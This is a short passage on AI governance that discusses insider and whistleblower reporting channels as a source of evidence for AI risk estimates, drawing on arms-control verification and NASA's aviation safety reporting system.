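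Insiders could supply some of the missing evidence. The Office of Technology Assessment listed leaks, intelligence reports and interviews with defectors among the sources that supplement seismic data. For companies, Jackson and colleagues mention legal protection for those who disclose risks early. They also cite NASA's reporting system for aviation safety, which collects reports because airlines hesitated to give them directly to regulators. A similar channel for AI would be most useful for risk estimates, since an employee may be the only person who can tell a regulator that the company first calculated a higher figure. Few employees are likely to use it in a country that imprisons people for talking to foreign inspectors.
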